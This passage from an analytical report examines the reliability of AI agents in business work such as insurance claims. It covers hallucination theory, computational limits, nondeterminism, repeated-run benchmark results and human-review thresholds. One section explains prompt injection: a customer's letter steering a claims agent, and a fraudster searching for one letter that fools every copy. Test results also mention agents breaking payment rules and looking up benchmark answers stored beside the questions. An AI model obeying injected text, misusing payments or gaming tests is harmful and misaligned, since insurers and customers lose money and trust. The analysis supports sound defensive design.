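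According to Kalai and colleagues, language models' errors start in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Suppose someone takes equal numbers of true and plausible false statements and tries to tell them apart using the probability the model assigns to each. The model's error rate when it generates text will be at least about twice the error rate on this sorting task. The result assumes that, among all plausible statements, false ones far outnumber true ones. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, which here means roughly that its probabilities match how often such statements occur in the training text.

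A model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns, but it can't identify the birthday of somebody the training text never mentions, since every date looks equally plausible. In a simplified setting, the rate of hallucination on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This share matters because it is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out altogether, and estimating it this way goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and Vempala derived an earlier version of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), where they warned readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable.

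Most facts about an insurer's individual customers appear in the training text at most once, so the bound is a problem for a model that answers questions about them from memory, but it has little bearing on an agent that looks up the customer's record.

Later stages of training should teach a model to abstain when it lacks the answer, but the usual tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong, yet it has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

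"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for errors in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 90%, an error loses nine points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses one point on average. A firm could choose t by comparing the cost of a wrong payout with the saving from an automated one.

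If this account is right, confident errors are a temporary limit, though leading models were still far from overcoming it in 2025. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions together with scoring rules equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points per error. All four models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues also tested a version of each model that answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. With the penalty stated, this version scored better than the unmodified model in every case.

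Models also differ widely on the same task, which suggests that much of their error doesn't come from a limit they all share. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented microbe names and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". Individual models described between 0.5% and 92% of the invented species as if they were real. GPT-5-nano had the lowest rate, lower than the full GPT-5's 2.5%. But a model that answered "NA" to everything would get a perfect score, so a low rate doesn't show that a model recognises real species.

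OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues instead that computational limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, and that rewarding guesses in scoring raises it further.

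The best case for permanence, in my reading of the dispute, is 

Bowen Xu argues that language models have a permanent reliability limit in an open world because they learn from a finite past and the future can differ from it. A new kind of fraud or an unfamiliar policy clause may resemble familiar cases so closely that the model answers when it should abstain. Training a second model to detect these errors doesn't solve the problem, since the detector has also learned from a finite past. This argument does apply to whole systems, but it applies equally to people, as Xu acknowledges, so it gives no reason to expect that agents will always do worse than the staff they assist.

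### Tasks that need too much computation

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, or word fragment, it produces. If a task needs more computation than the model does before it answers, the model can't reliably get it right, however well it was trained. Nor can it reliably check someone else's answer if checking takes as much computation as doing the task.

Xu and colleagues derive a list of tasks that existing language models cannot always perform. They assume that these models run in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so no such model can do it for large enough n. There are already 1,048,576 strings of 20 letters. Other tasks on the list are impossible for these models only if P ≠ NP, a widely believed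 but unproven conjecture. It implies that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but that no fast method can find in every case.

One task on the list, subset sum, resembles a common job in accounting. A customer pays a single amount for several invoices without saying which ones, and someone has to find the invoices that add up to it. With 30 open invoices, there are more than a billion combinations, so a model that answers immediately can't have tried them all. Someone can check a proposed match by adding up its invoices, but checking that no combination matches can be as hard as the search itself.

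One reply is that a model can reason for longer. Each extra token brings more computation, so writing out intermediate steps lets a model solve problems that it would get wrong if it answered at once. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. But models read words in chunks such as "EEP", and spelling the word out also gets around that, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of extra computation. Longer reasoning also becomes impractical when the computation a task requires doubles with every additional invoice.

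Tools change the bound further, because a model can write a short program for the invoice problem and have a computer run it, which is easy for 30 invoices. The remaining limits apply to all computers, and Kalai and colleagues note that they would bind even an AI with superhuman abilities. Businesses already work within these limits. For example, software that plans delivery routes usually looks for a good route without proving that it is the best one.

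An outside checker can also make the system far more reliable than the model. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proves a simple bound for robots. A model proposes a plan, a checker accepts or rejects it, and the process repeats for at most q rounds. If the checker accepts a bad plan with probability no higher than ε, the chance that the system ends up with a bad plan is at most

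q × ε

With ten rounds and a checker that accepts one in 10,000 bad plans, the system produces a bad plan at most once in 1,000 attempts, however poor the model is. A poor model will often run out of rounds, and the system then returns no plan.

The bound applies only if the checker's error rate holds for every bad plan, regardless of what the model proposed before. Software that adds up invoices meets this condition. A second language model that judges whether a policy covers storm damage probably doesn't, because an unusual clause may mislead it every time. The computational argument is therefore sound for a model that must answer on its own, but it limits a business system only where nobody can supply a suitable tool or checker.

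### Instructions and data in one stream

An agent that handles insurance claims has to read text written by people outside the firm, some of whom want money they aren't entitled to. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents take in such text. Before each call to the model, software combines the user's request with source files, bug reports, settings and error messages in a single block of text called the context window. A claims agent's context window would similarly contain the insurer's instructions and the customer's letter.

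The argument for a permanent weakness is that a language model processes instructions and data as one sequence, and only its learned behaviour determines which parts it treats as instructions. Someone who controls part of the data may therefore be able to redirect the agent, which security researchers call prompt injection. A conventional program can pass a customer's name to a database separately from the command, so that the database never executes the name, whatever it contains. Language models have no equally strict separation, because they use the same process to follow an instruction and to interpret a document.

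Developers can train models to prioritise the operator's instructions and add filters that look for hostile text. These measures make models harder to redirect, but most of them also rely on learned judgement. Jha and colleagues surveyed 142 studies and found that most defences rely on a model's judgement and address isolated threats. Their finding concerns existing defences and does not rule out better ones. A future design might keep instructions and data apart inside the model, which would remove the argument's main premise.

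A low average error rate protects less against fraud than against ordinary mistakes. An agent that misinterprets one in a million honest letters would satisfy most insurers, but a fraudster can search for a rare letter that fools it and send that letter repeatedly. Every copy of the model is likely to have the same weakness. Fraudsters deceive human claims handlers too, but a letter that fools one handler won't necessarily fool another.

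The firm can reduce the damage by restricting what a deceived agent can do. It might let the agent read letters and recommend payments, while ordinary software caps the amount and takes the bank account from existing records. A hostile letter could still cause a wrong recommendation, but the money couldn't go to a new account. Jha and colleagues list enforceable limits on an agent's authority as an open research problem, and find that the risks increase with that authority.

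A calculator or a checker lets a firm trust an agent with more, but the protection against hostile text works by withholding permissions. Even when it succeeds, the agent has less autonomy than its abilities would justify. This limit applies mainly to agents that read text from outsiders and can also do serious harm. An agent that reconciles a firm's own ledgers is much less exposed.

### Different answers from the same input

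Language models normally choose each token with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score, so the same input should always give the same output, but in practice the output can still vary. This variation is unacceptable in some critical systems. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the American aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to run deterministically.

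One cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

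The chips that run language models split long sums into parts and add the parts in parallel. How they split a sum can depend on how many requests they are processing at once, so other customers' traffic can slightly change the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Usually this makes no difference, but when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny change can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

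A firm or its supplier can remove this source of variation by making the chip add the numbers in the same order however many requests it handles. The chip then runs more slowly, because it can no longer use whichever arrangement is fastest for the current load. The firm also has to keep the same model version and the same type of hardware. The variation therefore comes from the system that runs the model.

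An agent that always gives the same output for the same input helps an auditor reproduce a decision, but the decision can still be wrong. The agent will repeat a mistake every time it gets that input, and voting among repeated runs won't help because every run gives the same answer. Real customers also word the same request in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness to rewording as a separate requirement, with the example of a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Two claims for the same spoiled food could still receive different payouts because the customers described the power cut differently.

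### Why errors above zero can still be rare enough

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal proof and strengthen it by showing that there is a single set of facts about which every possible language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. They then prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can still be made as close to zero as one likes.

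The two results are consistent because a model can fail on infinitely many inputs that are, even taken together, very unlikely to occur. Suppose a model misreads every accident report longer than a million pages. There are infinitely many possible reports of that length, but no customer will send one. The proof of inevitability is about the number of inputs on which a model fails, and it doesn't show how often a business will encounter them, which is what matters to the business.

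The positive result from Suzuki and colleagues doesn't show that anybody has enough data. They also set aside cases in which real inputs differ from the training data, so the result doesn't resolve Bowen Xu's worry about a changing world.

Even the strictest industries set error targets above zero. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an industrial safety standard whose highest level requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000. To justify permanent limits on autonomy, an argument would have to show that the whole system has a minimum error rate higher than the process can tolerate. The diagonal proof gives no such rate, and Imamura says that his theorem doesn't estimate one. The bound from facts that appear only once gives a number, but only for pretrained models that answer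 from memory.

A system can meet a reliability target without a better model if it abstains from uncertain cases and passes them to people. Suppose an insurer accepts one wrong decision in every 1,000 automated claims, and its agent gets 2% wrong when it decides them all. If the agent passes the 30% of claims with the lowest confidence to staff and gets only 0.05% of the others wrong, it meets the target, even though it is no better at difficult claims. Any lasting limit would then determine what share of claims still need a person, and the agent could have full autonomy over the rest. Only tests can show whether an agent's confidence separates easy claims from difficult ones this well.

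The argument that models cannot reliably separate instructions from data comes closest to supporting a lasting technical limit, because an attacker can deliberately choose inputs that make the model fail. Suzuki and colleagues' conclusion that rare failures are negligible does not cover such attacks, since it assumes that inputs arrive with fixed probabilities. The limit would last only as long as models lack a reliable way to make this separation, and it restricts some permissions much more than others. For example, an insurer whose agent almost never misjudged an honest claim would still have good reason not to let it change the bank account that receives the payment.

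## Repeated-run tests of agents

Most tests of AI agents run each task once and report the share of tasks the agent completes. A single run can't show whether the agent would complete the same task again. To find out, researchers give the agent each task several times under the same conditions.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their runs on a set of 100 claims. The steady agent always gets the same 80 claims right and the other 20 wrong, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every claim in each run. An insurer could learn which kinds of claim the steady agent gets wrong and send those to staff. The erratic agent might get any claim wrong, so staff would have to check them all.

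Two measures of repeated runs distinguish these agents. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Over five runs, the steady agent scores 80% on both. The erratic agent has a pass@5 of 99.97% but a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or 33%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several versions of a change and keep one that passes the tests. Pass^k is closer to what a claims department needs, because customers with the same claim each get one run and expect the same answer.

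### The Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran 15 models on two sets of tasks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026.

One set was GAIA, 165 questions with short, unambiguous answers. The agent has to browse the web, open files and reason over several steps to answer them. People usually get more than 90% right. The other was τ-bench, in which the agent works in an airline's customer service. A simulated customer asks it to change or cancel a booking, and the agent must follow the airline's policies while it reads and edits a database. It passes if the database ends up in the right state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

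Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions with the typos and abbreviations of real users, made tools fail at random, and changed data formats, such as writing a departure time as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, checked the records of the runs for broken rules.

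From these runs the researchers calculated scores for four properties:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy it keeps when the conditions change.
- Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, and how much harm follows when it does.

None of the scores measures reliability in the engineering sense. Rabanser and colleagues explain that calculating it would require an agreed definition of failure and a known mix of tasks, and neither exists yet for agents.

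### The consistency formula and its correction

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

The agent's overall score is the average of its task scores. The formula measures agreement between runs rather than success, so a task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. The scores are somewhat inflated because five runs can never split evenly. An agent that passes or fails each run by chance should score zero, but it would average 0.2 over five runs.

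The preprint used a different formula, which contained a mistake. It compared the variation between runs with the largest variation possible at the observed success rate, but applied a small-sample correction only to the variation between runs. With four successes in five runs, the estimated variation was 0.20 and the supposed maximum was 0.16. This made the score negative, and the software reset it to zero. Every task with both successes and failures therefore scored zero, whether the agent had succeeded four times or twice.

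Four readers independently reported the mistake. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the preprint, put outcome consistency at between 30% and 75%. In the final version, the scores on GAIA range from 0.58 to 0.84. The new formula accounts for only part of the difference, because the researchers also added models and fixed their test software between the two versions. Even so, the preprint's figures make agents look more erratic than they are.

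### Results by dimension

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability rose slowly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible gains on GAIA. *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' dashboard, lists the underlying scores. The table compares two upgrades, from GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning (December 2025) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), and from Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026).

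| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **τ-bench** | | | | |
| Success rate | 60.3% | 79.5% | 59.0% | 80.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Rule compliance | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| **GAIA** | | | | |
| Success rate | 33.2% | 62.8% | 46.7% | 79.2% |
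| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and it improved in every column pair. GPT-5.2 scored 0.73 on τ-bench (airline, clean), meaning its confidence was off by 27 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 11 points.

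Discrimination is how well the agent's confidence separates its correct results from its wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. An agent can be well calibrated and still discriminate badly. If it is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer, its calibration is perfect, but nobody can tell from its confidence which answers to check. Gemini 3.5 Flash moved in this direction on GAIA, where its calibration rose to 0.79 while its discrimination fell to 0.57, according to the dashboard's *Provider* page for Google. This may be because newer models now solve the tasks on which failure used to be obvious, and the failures that remain look like successes. Discrimination matters for autonomy because it affects how much work a firm can safely leave unreviewed.

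Agents also became much better at following rules. *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that this March 2024 model followed every rule in only 36% of tasks. GPT-5.5 did so in 94% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 97%. The most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use agents for payments.

Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but the test of failing tools was mild. The test software injected a fault into 20% of calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried each failed call up to three times, with a rising chance of success. These retries would have fixed about nine in ten faults, so the agent would have seen an error in roughly 2% of its calls. GPT-5.2 still lost 38% of its accuracy on GAIA under this test, while GPT-5.5 lost none.

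Rewording caused more trouble than broken tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 31% of its accuracy on GAIA when the researchers rephrased the questions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 12%. Most leading models lost little on τ-bench, perhaps because a misread request there still leads to one of a few permitted actions, while on GAIA it can send the agent on a different search. A firm that gives its agent a short list of permitted actions may therefore gain some robustness without a better model.

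Outcome consistency hardly changed between the two OpenAI models but rose for Google's, so the flat trend across all 15 models doesn't hold for every developer. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their costs varied a lot between runs. Consistency also varied with the type of work. GPT-5.5's overall consistency, which includes its actions and costs, was 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to the dashboard's *Agent* page.

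### Consistency and accuracy

A higher success rate raises the consistency score by itself. Each success rate has a lowest possible score, which an agent gets if it is equally likely to fail at every task. That minimum is zero at a 50% success rate, 0.36 at 80%, and 0.81 at 95%. An agent that improves from 50% to 80% can therefore get a higher consistency score even though its failures are as random as before.

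One can adjust for this by measuring how far an agent's score lies along the range from its minimum to 1. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 73% of the way and Gemini 3.5 Flash 76%, so most of the apparent gain came from higher accuracy. On τ-bench, the same upgrade raised the figure from 72% to 77%. With the OpenAI upgrade, it rose from 53% to 57% on GAIA but fell from 79% to 74% on τ-bench. These small changes in both directions support the claim that consistency has barely improved independently of accuracy.

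The same figures are more encouraging about where failures occur. An agent close to 100% on this scale fails at the same tasks every time, like the steady agent at the start. At around 75%, about three quarters of the variation in an agent's results comes from which task it is doing, and the rest from chance. This matches the pattern in METR's data and is another reason to sort work by type.

Rabanser and colleagues also report that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its runs differ more. Part of the pattern may come from how consistency is calculated. On the dashboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the weakest agent answered 12.9% of questions correctly but has a consistency of 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash. An agent that fails so often can't score below 0.55 for consistency, because repeated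 failures count as consistent. Its consistency is of no use to a business, which would want to know how consistently the agent succeeds.

### Doubts about the measurements

The researchers tested each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes its actions on. A different scaffold can more than double a model's accuracy. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test in which agents reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33% with the researchers' general-purpose scaffold, which they used for GAIA, and 78% with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. The leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* now declares the benchmark solved. A better scaffold might not improve consistency as much as accuracy, but we can't infer a model's limits from a test with one scaffold.

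The tasks also had faults. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 53% of the time on the original τ-bench tasks, where errors in the answer key penalised agents that had done the right thing, and 72% of the time on the 26 verified tasks. On GAIA, agents could find the correct answers in a file stored beside the question, or on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. Missing software also made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. The final version fixes these problems, which would have made agents look more consistent than they were, because agents always succeed when they look up the answer and always fail when they can't open the file.

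With so few tasks, chance also has a large effect. If one τ-bench task changes from five successes to three, the agent's consistency falls by 0.04, which is more than the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Discrimination is probably even less certain, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on 26 tasks produces only about 26 failed runs, many of them repeated failures at the same few tasks.

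Newer models may also have faced a slightly harder test of consistency. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, to remove deliberate randomness. Users can't change this setting on reasoning models, so those ran with their suppliers' defaults. Two of the eight models released up to May 2025 were reasoning models, compared with four of the seven released later. The difference in settings could therefore hide some improvement in the models. However, a firm that needs a higher temperature for good results may get less consistency than the researchers measured.

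The overall reliability score depends on how the researchers weighted its parts. It is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and consistency is itself the average of three scores, for outcomes, actions and resource use. Whether the agent reaches the same outcome twice therefore counts for only a ninth of the total. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, outcome consistency on τ-bench rose by 0.13, but combined consistency rose by only 0.03 because the newer model varied its actions more. That variation might matter to an auditor who has to reconstruct decisions, but it won't matter to a customer waiting for a refund.

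Rabanser and colleagues sensibly keep safety separate from the overall score, because an average would hide rare disasters. But this means that the headline finding of slow progress leaves out rule compliance, where agents made some of their largest gains. That result is among the most important for anyone deciding whether to give an agent more permissions, although GPT-4o judged the violations and may have missed some.

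### Whether enough accuracy would settle the matter

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but they think better models will make separate work on reliability unnecessary only if accuracy is nearly perfect. Current agents are far from that level, and the researchers expect people to keep designing harder tests as models improve. Until agents reach it, two with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how safely a firm can use them, as the steady and erratic agents did.

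The reply is convincing for GAIA but less so for a particular business process. Researchers replace a benchmark once models master it, but spoiled-food claims stay much the same from year to year. If agents keep improving, their accuracy on such claims could approach 100% even while they remain erratic on the newest benchmarks.

How reliable an agent has to be depends on the work. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that an agent working alone where the stakes are high would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course for this, but say they could be wrong, because a straight line through the agents' reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be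 as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much effort as going from 90% to 99%. Their tests can't settle whether they are right, since no agent in them was anywhere near 99%.

A test of this size also couldn't certify an agent that was reliable enough. As a rule of thumb, if an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. A perfect result in all 130 τ-bench runs would therefore show only that the agent fails less than about 2.3% of the time. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability would take around 3,000 failure-free runs, and 99.999% would take 300,000. A large insurer could collect 3,000 finished claims fairly quickly by having the agent propose decisions while staff continue to make them. Most processes can't provide 300,000 runs before deployment, so a firm that insists on 99.999% will have to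 rely on other safeguards.

The required level also depends on whether a person checks the agent's work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to a claims handler who checks its drafts, but it would be unacceptable if it paid claims alone. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose that firms set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a trial into production. Under such a rule, an agent would be allowed more autonomy as its scores improved.

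### Failures after an upgrade

When a firm replaces its model, it needs to know whether the new model fails at the same tasks as the old one. An average score doesn't show this. Suppose an agent reliably fails at 100 of 1,000 types of claim, and the firm sends those 100 types to staff. A better model then fails at only 50 types. If these are among the original 100, staff already handle them, and the firm can return the other 50 to the agent. If they are 50 different types, the agent will handle them without review and get them wrong, so the firm will have more uncaught errors than before even though the new model is more accurate.

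The published success rates set an upper limit on how many failures can persist from one model to the next. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 53% of its GAIA runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 21%, so at most 39% of the earlier failures can have persisted. On τ-bench, the limit for the same upgrade is 47%. For the upgrade from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the limit is 52% on τ-bench and 56% on GAIA. On both benchmarks, therefore, most of the earlier failures disappeared with the Gemini upgrade, and at least 44% did with the GPT upgrade.

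These limits don't show how many of the remaining failures are ones the old model also had. Finding out requires comparing the two models task by task. The dashboard already displays each agent's consistency on each task, but a high score can mean steady failure, and a low score doesn't show whether the agent usually succeeded or failed. The comparison needs each model's success rate on every task, which a firm can easily measure on its own work by running both models several times on a fixed set of past cases. If the failures mostly carry over, the firm can keep its list of exceptions and shorten it with each upgrade. If they don't, it has to repeat its tests before giving the new model the old one's permissions, and a firm that upgrades every few months might reasonably decide that a fixed approval step is cheaper.

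### A flat trend and a lasting limit

If consistency stays flat while accuracy rises, this could be an early sign of a lasting technical limit, but it could equally mean that developers haven't tried to improve consistency. Rabanser and colleagues note that calibration and safety got better, which suggests that developers trained for them, although the companies don't disclose enough to confirm this. Consistency may also be harder to train. The case for a lasting limit would be stronger if a developer trained specifically for consistency across several generations of models and made no progress.

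The tests also don't show failure rates levelling off, which we would expect if there were a lasting technical limit. GPT-5.5 failed 48% less often than GPT-5.2 on the customer-service tasks and 44% less often on the general questions. However, two years is a short period in which to detect a limit, and the tests don't include models released after May 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

Firms can also correct some of this inconsistency, on tasks that an agent usually gets right, by paying for several runs and using the majority answer. If the agent is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five runs is right 94% of the time.

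Rabanser and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, in their blog post that an agent might explore different ways of doing a task during development and then follow one fixed plan once it is in use. This would make it more like a structured workflow, in which people set the sequence of steps in advance and the agent carries out individual steps. Its results would vary less, so a firm could let it run for longer without review, but it would have fewer decisions to make about how to do the work.

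## Tests of agents working under human review

When a person checks an agent's work before it takes effect, the firm needs the two together to be reliable. Passing uncertain claims to staff can raise reliability to the firm's target, but only if the staff catch the agent's errors.

Suppose an agent decides 95% of claims correctly and the insurer needs 99%. Out of 1,000 claims, the agent gets 50 wrong and the insurer can tolerate ten, so reviewers have to correct 40. If the agent's confidence doesn't help predict which claims it got wrong, reviewers have to read 800 claims, or 80%, to find 40 errors. They have to read only 40 claims, or 4%, if the agent flags its errors perfectly.

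Both figures assume that reviewers catch every error they see. If they catch nine in ten and the agent's confidence is uninformative, they have to read 889 claims, or 89%. More generally, let e be the agent's error rate, t the error rate the firm tolerates, and d the share of errors that reviewers catch. Without useful confidence, the share of cases they must review is

(1 − t/e) / d

In the example, t/e is one fifth. If reviewers catch fewer than 80% of the errors, the formula gives more than 100%, so the insurer misses its target even if the reviewers read every claim.

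Halving the agent's error rate to 2.5% would cut the review share only from 80% to 60%. Better discrimination could save reviewers far more time even if accuracy stayed the same, but in the Princeton tests discrimination improved with some model upgrades and worsened with others.

### The READY study

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, turned this reasoning into a test. They work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation services and so gains if firms decide they need such tests. They search for the cheapest oversight policy that meets a reliability target. An oversight policy is a rule that determines which of an agent's actions or results go to a person and which take effect directly. In this study, results below a confidence threshold went to a reviewer and the rest took effect directly.

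The researchers ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent gets a patient's hospital record and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For that question, it has to find the relevant blood tests from before and after the scan and apply the clinical standard. The agent answers yes, no, "indeterminate" because data is missing, or "indeterminate" because the evidence is medically ambiguous, and states its confidence as a percentage.

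Chatrath and colleagues split the cases at random into two halves of 375. On the first half, they looked for the threshold that sent the fewest cases to review while beating the target by five percentage points. They then applied that threshold, unchanged, to the second half. A policy passed only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability in the second half met the target. A threshold that only just meets the target on the cases used to choose it will often miss the target on new cases. Adding the five-point margin raised the share of policies that passed from 46% to 95%.

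On the first half of the cases, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach the 76% accuracy target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5 scored higher on discrimination, at 0.68 against GPT-5.4's 0.60. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and discrimination were almost unrelated, so a firm can't infer one from the other.

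| System | Accuracy without review | Review share at 71% target | Review share at 76% target | Review share at 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.8% | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 1.9% | 21.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 12.0% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 12.5% (failed the check) | 39.2% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 33.6% | 100% | 100% |

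"Equal accuracy" is a generous description of the two systems in the main comparison. They were level on the first half of the cases, but on the second half Sonnet 5 was right 75.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 69.3%, based on adding up the published results for each type of answer. This gap doesn't explain away the difference in review, because the thresholds came from the first half.

Some of the differences also come from how coarsely models state their confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values, and none of the thresholds they allowed met the target with the margin, so every case went to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate on the first half, and Qwen's confidence scores better separated right answers from wrong ones. But Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by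 11 points. Developers could probably fix this by training models to use more of the scale, so the limit may be temporary.

### Higher targets and the assumed reviewer

A reliability of 76% is far too low for a payments system, and the share of cases sent to human review increases quickly with a higher target. At a target of 85%, all 16 systems sent more than 90% of cases to a person.

This result mostly follows from an assumption about people, so it is not strong evidence that agents can't take over demanding work. Nobody reviewed the audits in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewed case comes out right 90% of the time. A target of 85% plus the five-point margin is also 90%, so the procedure can meet it only by sending practically every case to the reviewers. The researchers point out that no target above 90% is reachable under this assumption, however good the agent's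 confidence signal is.

A reviewer in the READY model gets one case in ten wrong, even if the agent had it right. A reviewer who catches nine of the agent's errors in ten, by contrast, leaves its correct answers alone. The claims agent is right 95% of the time, so sending random claims to the model's reviewer would make the results worse. The model fits a specialist who redoes the audit from the beginning better than one who checks a finished answer.

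The results depend heavily on how accurate the reviewers are assumed to be. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis for 31 targets up to 85%, using the same saved runs. The average review share was 76% with reviewers who are right 80% of the time, 53% with reviewers who are right 90% of the time, and 39% with perfect reviewers. The definition of success also matters. In 22% of runs the agent made a serious mistake in its procedure, sometimes while still reaching the right verdict. When the researchers counted those runs as failures, the average review share rose from 53% to 70%.

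The study covers a single workflow. Unlike most business processes, an audit looks back at finished treatment and changes nothing, so a person can review it at the end. An agent that pays suppliers may need approval halfway through, and the reviewer's answer changes what the agent does next. The READY method allows for this, but the researchers haven't tested such a case. Their percentages are therefore weak evidence of how agents would perform on claims or payments, though the method would work there if a firm had enough past cases with known answers.

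The researchers also compared their confidence rule with a cruder one that also sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a person. They expected the cruder rule to waste reviewers' time, but on average it needed slightly less review, 48.9% against 53.0%. Indeterminate verdicts were wrong about half the time, and definite ones about a quarter of the time. Sorting work by type can therefore work as well as asking the agent how sure it is, and a firm can use both.

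### Whether reviewers notice the errors

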